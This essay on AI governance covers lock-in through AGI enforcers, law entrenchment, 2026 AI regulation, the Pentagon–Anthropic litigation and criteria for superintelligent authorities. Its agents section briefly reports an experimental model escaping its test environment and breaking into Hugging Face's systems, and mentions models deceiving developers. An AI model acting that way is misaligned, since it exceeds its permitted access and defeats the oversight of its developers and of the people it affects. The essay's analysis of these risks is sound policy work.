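No legal method has yet made a rule permanent, partly because the people who enforce it die and their successors think differently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, could change this. The philosopher William MacAskill restates their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He supposes that one government or alliance dominates the world and wants to fix its constitution for good. It could:

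1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal;
2. give the AGI control over military and police machines, and have it stop anyone from building machines that are not loyal to the constitution;
3. store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident destroys them all;
4. reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions have kept its goals.

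MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

The third step is the most secure, because computers copy data exactly and can correct errors. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the keepers compare all the copies annually and restore the version most of them share. With three copies, the chance that most become corrupted in the same year is about 0.03%. With five it is about 0.001%, which gives the data a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years. But this assumes the copies fail independently. A design flaw or a stolen password could affect all five at once, and exact copying also preserves any mistake in the original.

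The first step assumes that developers can reliably give an AI system a chosen goal, which nobody can do yet. In the fourth step, if the keepers woke the original after a thousand years, it would know nothing about the world it was judging. Somebody would have to brief it, perhaps the versions it was meant to check. If it learned enough to judge for itself, its reading of the constitution might change too.

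The economist Robin Hanson makes a related point in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's earlier book. Cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change greatly. Software does not die either, but it "rots", meaning that a program can stop working because everything around it has changed, even if its code has not. Hanson is right that immortality alone does not produce stability. But Finnveden and his co-authors also rely on an institution being able to consult exact copies of its founders, which no city has been able to do.

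The second step assumes that machines do the work of soldiers and police, and that no rival can defeat them. People could no longer end a regime by refusing its orders. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had trained an AGI to imitate him closely, then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Jefferson's argument would not help in that case, because it depends on lawmakers dying.

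Hanson doubts that a single power would take over. MacAskill replies that rules could become locked in without one. If defence became much easier than attack, several regimes could each hold their own territory indefinitely. Two states could also have AGI enforce a treaty between them, provided each could verify that the other's military machines would obey the treaty. This would solve the commitment problem in arms control, so even well-meaning governments might find it attractive.

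A regime could become permanent in stages. MacAskill thinks that leaders who were secure for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Their risk of losing power would also have to fall from term to term. If it stayed at 10% per term, they would have only a 48% chance of lasting seven terms, or 1,270 years. If it halved each term, from 10% to 5% and so on, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. For good institutions to last, the risk of catastrophe has to fall in the same way, so the tools that make them last would serve a tyrant equally well.

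MacAskill thinks lasting effects of this kind are reasonably likely this century, but he is not confident. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, calls his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*. It seems reasonable to doubt that lock-in would last billions of years. But a mistake that lasted five hundred years would be bad enough, and the machines could work far less perfectly and still keep it in place that long.

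### Buying time and keeping alternatives

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted a "long reflection", a period in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Ord has suggested it might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. It would begin only after people had brought the risk of catastrophe close to zero, so it would not help them reduce that risk in the first place.

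Hanson objects in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021) that preventing irreversible change for centuries would require something like a world government. People would get used to a static world, and a small group might be able to veto any proposal to end it, so the reflection could become the lock-in it was meant to prevent. MacAskill's book acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", that people must lock in some institutions to prevent worse lock-in, but this does not explain how to keep the guardians of those institutions from staying too long. *The Long (Self-)Correction* criticizes the proposal for seeming to treat too little time to think as humanity's main problem, when people's own judgement may be unsafe.

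In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim, a society in a good position to choose its future. The broader aim is easier to accept than the long reflection because it lets people change things while they argue.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill makes the more modest suggestion that major new laws and institutions should need fresh approval after, say, 20 years. The limit could instead be an amount of computation, because a calendar limit would come much too late if AI made society change ten times as fast. Twenty years would then bring as much change as two centuries do now.

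His precedent is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But Intelsat's members wanted a working network, so they had little reason to let the project collapse. Holders of emergency powers, by contrast, can routinely renew them, as Venice's Council of Ten did.

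A scheduled review is less disruptive, because the old rules continue if nobody agrees on new ones. Jefferson moved towards this idea in an 1816 letter, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly, which proposed that the Virginia constitution provide a "solemn opportunity" for revision every nineteen or twenty years. New York asks its voters every twenty years whether to hold a constitutional convention, and in 2017 about 83% said no. Reviews avoid the gap between governments that Madison warned about, but they do little to stop a powerful group from keeping the rules it prefers.

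Finally, several jurisdictions can try different rules at once. If one country licenses AI systems and another relies on insurance, each can learn from the other's mistakes, and people can leave a place whose rules have gone badly wrong. Hanson trusts this sort of competition more than central deliberation. It suits most AI law, but it would be reckless for pandemic viruses, where one country's failed experiment could kill people everywhere. Countries could keep most of the variety by agreeing on a shared minimum and leaving each free to go further, as US states can protect more rights than federal law does.

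### Which parts of an AI law to entrench

These ideas can guide the design of a national law on frontier AI. The arrangement below is only an illustration, and it assumes a country whose constitution allows entrenchment.

| Part of the law | Who can change it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds, required tests, reporting forms | The regulator, with published reasons and 60 days' notice | They will be out of date within a few years |
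| Penalties, licence fees, the legal status of AI agents | An ordinary majority, with a compulsory review every ten years | People disagree about them and will know more later |
| The regulator's independence and minimum budget, inspectors' right of entry, coverage of the government's own systems | Two-thirds of the legislature, in two votes with an election in between | Those in power gain most from removing them |
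| Elections, independent courts, and a ban on giving any person or machine power that nobody can take back | Nobody | Without them, people could not correct the other parts |

Changes to the parts of a law that are easy to amend can undo the parts that are hard to amend. A regulator friendly to the companies could raise the compute threshold until the law covered none of them, which would leave even protected inspectors with nothing to inspect. The law should therefore cap how far the regulator can loosen a threshold in one year without a vote of the legislature. Tightening could be quicker, provided that emergency restrictions expire unless the legislature confirms them.

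The permanent rules should contain only the means of correcting mistakes, not predictions about technology. A ban on making pandemic viruses therefore fits better in the third row than in the last. The ban depends on a judgement about biology, and a future method of making vaccines might give people a good reason to revise it. MacAskill similarly wants decisions about AI rights to be temporary, because nobody yet knows enough to make them well.

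Even that part could be mistaken. Later generations might invent something better than elections, and a permanent clause would make it hard for them to adopt it. Germany's Basic Law has a possible way around this problem. Under Article 146, it lapses when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, though it is disputed whether they could use that article to abandon the protected principles.

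### Who may change the rules for change

The table also leaves out the rule for amending the table. If an ordinary majority could change that rule, it could abolish the two-thirds requirement and then make any change it wanted. Something close to this happened in Britain, where a 2011 law said that calling an early election required the votes of two-thirds of MPs. In October 2019 the government failed to get that many votes. The next day the House of Commons set an election date by passing an ordinary bill, which needed only a simple majority.

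South Africa closed this gap by protecting the amendment rule itself. Changing the strictest amendment procedure takes 75% of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces, the same as changing the country's founding values. Germany's Article 79(3) does not explicitly protect itself. Most German lawyers think it is protected anyway, but that depends on judges interpreting it that way.

Each rule that protects another could itself be protected by a further rule, without end. Madison saw this in his reply to Jefferson. He asked what gives a majority the right to bind a minority, and answered that everyone must first have agreed to majority rule. Since people born later never did, he relied on tacit assent, meaning that they accept the rules if they do not object. He also knew that founders break such rules, because he had helped write a constitution that took effect once nine states approved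 it, although the Articles of Confederation required all thirteen to approve any change.

H. L. A. Hart answered that a legal system ultimately rests on officials' practice of accepting certain tests of what counts as law. This describes how the sequence stops but doesn't show that it stops in the right place. If it stops in the wrong place, officials can withdraw their acceptance, and citizens can stop cooperating, as the English did with James II.

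AI enforcers could remove that way out, because they would accept whatever they had been trained to accept. MacAskill expects that, by default, the governing board of a superintelligence project would have the final say over changes to the system's constitution. If the system were powerful enough, those few people would be sovereign. If nobody could change the constitution, any errors in it would be permanent. Dividing the power to change it among a court, a legislature and a foreign body would be safer than either arrangement, but somebody would still have to decide who replaces a member who dies or takes bribes. Until there is a better answer, the strongest reason to keep people in armies, police forces and courts is that they can refuse to comply.

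## Testing the present rules for advanced AI

Several laws now cover advanced AI, though nobody wrote them to meet the eight requirements for a rule of law for technology. Checking them against those requirements is still useful, because a law can tightly restrict companies while leaving the government unconstrained. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* argues that people comparing countries usually look at how heavily each one regulates AI, when they should ask whether law also constrains the regulators.

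### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of the present rules for advanced AI. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them. If the compute used to train a model exceeds a set threshold, its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. It can also require them to withdraw a model.

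The Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also banned apps that make fake nude pictures of people, starting on 2 December 2026.

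California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody may soon die or be badly hurt. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on mostly the same companies from 1 January 2027. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to supervise them. Neither state requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

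The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, set up a nominally voluntary review that gives the government early access to powerful models, mainly to look for cybersecurity dangers. The Justice Department also has a task force to challenge state AI laws.

Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares. None had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in what else they would do:

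- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

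This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters of any bill that has not passed by then will have to introduce it again.

Finally, the leading companies have their own safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each list dangerous capabilities, test for them and promise stronger safeguards when a model gets close to having one. But the companies can weaken these promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. California's law requires a company to follow the framework it has published, but the company can still rewrite that framework.

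### Scores against the eight requirements

The scores below run from 0, meaning no binding AI rule in force does the job, to 3, meaning such rules do nearly all of it. Bills and voluntary promises do not count. The scores are judgements, and a reasonable person could differ by a point on most of them.

| Requirement | Closest provision in force | Score | What would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|
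| Bind the strongest actors | EU fines of up to 3% of turnover | 1 | A government uses a system it would forbid a company to sell |
| Work across borders | The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU | 1 | A developer moves a forbidden project abroad and carries on |
| Keep pace | The Commission can change its own threshold | 2 | Models below the threshold match those above it, and regulators do nothing for a year |
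| Let others check | The Commission can demand documents and test models | 1 | A leak or accident reveals a danger that the official reports missed |
| Enforce fairly | Companies can go to independent courts | 2 | Officials punish a critic for conduct they accept from others |
| Cover AI agents | California's incident reports | 1 | An agent does serious harm and the victim finds nobody to sue |
| Last for centuries | None | 0 | A legislature repeals or starves the rules after a quiet decade |
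| Stay open to revision | Legislatures can amend all these laws | 3 | A known mistake stays in force for years |

The rules bind companies much more tightly than governments. The penalties for companies vary enormously between jurisdictions. A company with sales of $50 billion a year could owe the EU up to $1.5 billion, but California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. Governments mostly exempt themselves. The AI Act does not cover military and national security uses. American budget officials require federal agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems and to stop using those they cannot make safe, but a president can withdraw these instructions.

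The EU's influence abroad comes from its market. Companies often apply European standards everywhere because running several versions costs more, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels Effect". This gives the EU real influence over American companies that want European customers, but little over a Chinese military laboratory or a model that a company uses only inside its offices in California. There is also no treaty that limits the development of frontier AI.

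The Commission earns a 2 for keeping pace because it can change its threshold without new legislation, though it has been slow to do so. The sixteen-month delay to most of the high-risk duties is a worse sign, since the models those duties cover will have changed a lot by the end of 2027. The American executive is much faster. When the administration decided that Anthropic's Mythos model would be too dangerous in the wrong hands, it ordered the company to block foreign users. But such orders follow no published general rule, so companies cannot easily plan for them.

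Outside checks are weak because regulators mostly read what companies write about themselves. The Commission can test a model, but it has had enforcement powers for only four months. In the United States, evaluators such as METR need a company's invitation, and the company can still require redactions. The SAFE AI Act would fix much of this by placing government evaluators inside the companies.

California's law covers some of the risks from agents. A developer must report if it loses control of a model and somebody is hurt, or if a model deceives it in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But nobody has to register an agent, and it is unclear who is responsible for one when its operator can't be identified. Just Security mentions an experimental OpenAI model that got out of its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.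 American computer crime law generally applies only to people who meant to break in, so prosecutors may have nobody to charge for an accident like this.

None of these rules has special protection to make it last. The oldest, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024, and lawmakers have already weakened parts of it. The score of 0 is partly due to how new the rules are, and details such as compute thresholds should stay easy to change. The more serious problem is that the parts worth protecting, such as evaluators' access and regulators' budgets, are just as easy to remove. This also makes the 3 for openness to revision less impressive. The July amendment shows that European lawmakers can change course when standards are late, but industry can use the same flexibility to get rid of a rule that works.

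The scores add up to 11 out of 24, but the total does not mean much, because a framework that failed completely to restrain governments could be disastrous even if it scored 3 on everything else.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The score for fair enforcement depends heavily on one dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, as Anthropic had no technical means to enforce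 them and could not see how the military was using the model.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

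Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon produced its reasons afterwards. Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March that called Anthropic a "hostile party", and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to an agreement.

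Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. These powers were almost untested. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use, in September 2025.

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. The statute before her covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it "or otherwise subvert" it. She read this as aimed at covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government no longer claimed that it could.

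She also found that Hegseth had skipped the safeguards Congress built into the power. He had to tell congressional committees which less drastic measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his six identical letters. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael. Anthropic had no notice of the case against it and no chance to answer, even though the government showed no urgency. Lin concluded that the real purpose was to punish the company for criticising the government, which the First Amendment forbids.

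The government conceded that no statute allowed the order that military suppliers cut all ties with Anthropic. Lord Halifax's agents lost to John Entick for the same basic reason. Lin did not accept the claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reports that the government plans to appeal.

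Four weeks later, two of three appeals judges in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, a 2018 law on federal purchasing. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns the same refusal and the same product, but the 2018 law's list of threats ends with "otherwise manipulate", where the law in the California case has "otherwise subvert". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, which needs no bad motive. The judges therefore considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*" it does it. They also rejected the constitutional claims. The headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the company's refusal of contract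 terms, "Not Its Speech".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The different wording explains part of the disagreement between the rulings, but they also conflict over whether the government was punishing speech and how far judges should trust officials who cite national security. Anthropic won against one designation and remained excluded under the other.

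Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He agrees with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", but he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief for the government, and CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed one for Anthropic. The uncertainty he describes is a good reason to buy from another company, which Lin's ruling allows, but a weaker reason to use a power that also bars Anthropic from working as another contractor's supplier.

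Lawyers can reasonably disagree about what "manipulate" means. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The broad reading is a problem for the rule of law mainly because a supplier cannot tell in advance which contract terms will make it a security risk, since that depends on what the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Fuller would have objected to this unpredictability even if every official acted in good faith.

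On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In the most recent commentary, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November), Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the petition as undecided in mid-November.

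The case is some evidence that law can bind a powerful government. A judge stopped the wider ban within weeks, and the government had to defend itself with documents that did little to help its case. But Anthropic could afford to fight. It told the court that the government's measures, if reinstated, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company facing a loss on that scale might have given in before its case reached a judge.

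The dispute also showed how little law applied to the questions behind it. Congress had not decided whether AI may choose whom to kill, or how far the government may use it to watch Americans. Anthropic and the Pentagon were settling both questions by email. The public had no say, and would have had none if Anthropic had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. A law that set these limits would bind both sides, and neither would have to trust the other's judgement.

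### A test for superintelligent authorities

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (April 2026), Rost judges frameworks against a more distant situation. He uses six criteria from political theory and AI safety research to consider whether people could give a superintelligent system a limited official role, such as checking that countries keep a treaty.

| Criterion | Question | Result |
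|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens judge the reasons for its decisions? | Needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower bodies cannot? | Better design might help |
| Resilience | Would government keep working if it failed? | Better design might help |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
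| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

Rost judges a proposal inadequate if it fails any one criterion, and instead of giving it a numerical score, he sorts its failures by what it would take to fix them. This is more useful to a reformer than a total out of 24. Most of the gaps in today's laws are failures of design in his sense, since legislatures already know how to give inspectors a right of entry or make a penalty proportional to a company's size, but have not agreed to do it.

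He applies the criteria to human institutions before turning to superintelligence. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint him, so one check can fail while the others still work. With a superintelligent authority, several checks would depend on people being able to judge its work, so they would fail together.

That lesson applies to present laws too. Officials need to understand the technology to update a threshold, test a model and decide fairly whether a company broke the rules. If the companies hire most of the people who understand it, or the models become too hard to evaluate, three of the eight scores above would fall at once.

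The method assumes a single system that at least tries to do its job, and it leaves out relations between rival states and the transition to such a system. Its criteria overlap only partly with the eight requirements. They include legitimacy, which the eight leave out, but not binding the strongest actors or keeping up with technology. Rost also acknowledges that real institutions do not fully meet all six criteria, so it is odd that failing one is enough to reject a proposal.

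Another objection is that the result is built in. If legitimacy requires reasons that citizens can follow, a system defined as too clever to follow cannot be legitimate. Rost replies that his criteria are not rigged, because they produce mixed results for existing institutions. Those results show that the criteria can distinguish between human institutions, but they do not really answer the objection about superintelligence. The classification is also uncertain, because the failure of legitimacy would become a technical problem if researchers found ways to translate such a system's reasoning into terms people understand.

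### The case for existing law and gradual reform

People who think new AI laws are mostly unnecessary can cite Judge Lin's ruling as evidence. She restrained the president's cabinet with laws that don't mention AI: constitutional amendments from 1791, a 1946 statute on how agencies make decisions, and an ordinary purchasing law.

Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, adds that the law already limits what AI may do. About a fifth of American jobs require a licence, which a machine cannot hold. A superintelligent AI lawyer would still need a human lawyer to file its motions, and a doctor has to make the final diagnosis even if software has summarised all the evidence. American freight trains must have two crew members. Legislatures keep adding such rules, and in the past year seven states required human involvement in insurance decisions.

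These rules help explain why AI may change the economy more slowly than its abilities suggest, as Narayanan and Kapoor also expect. The rules put a responsible person between the system and a patient or client, and courts know how to deal with such people. Gradual reform also avoids expensive mistakes, such as the detailed duties for high-risk systems that the EU had to postpone.

But Rinehart is writing about how far AI will transform the economy, and he does not argue that licensing rules would prevent a catastrophe. Those rules apply when somebody offers a service to the public. A company does not need a professional licence to train a dangerous model in its own data centre, and somebody using a stolen model to design a virus will not apply for one. The September ruling also shows a drawback of relying on old statutes, since officials can stretch them to fit disputes that legislators never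 imagined.

Just Security describes a possible middle course. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens follow World Health Organization safety standards, which many countries have put into national law without a binding treaty. Governments could similarly require companies to develop the riskiest AI models only in secure facilities. The comparison suggests that standards can spread without a treaty, but pathogen laboratories, unlike AI companies, are not competing for an enormous market. In July, scientists from the leading AI companies and about 1,300 others sought help with this problem, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

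Existing law and gradual reform therefore look adequate for AI in medicine, hiring and most other fields, but not for models that could help cause a catastrophe. They also leave the government's own uses of AI largely to contracts and internal instructions, which the government can change whenever it likes.
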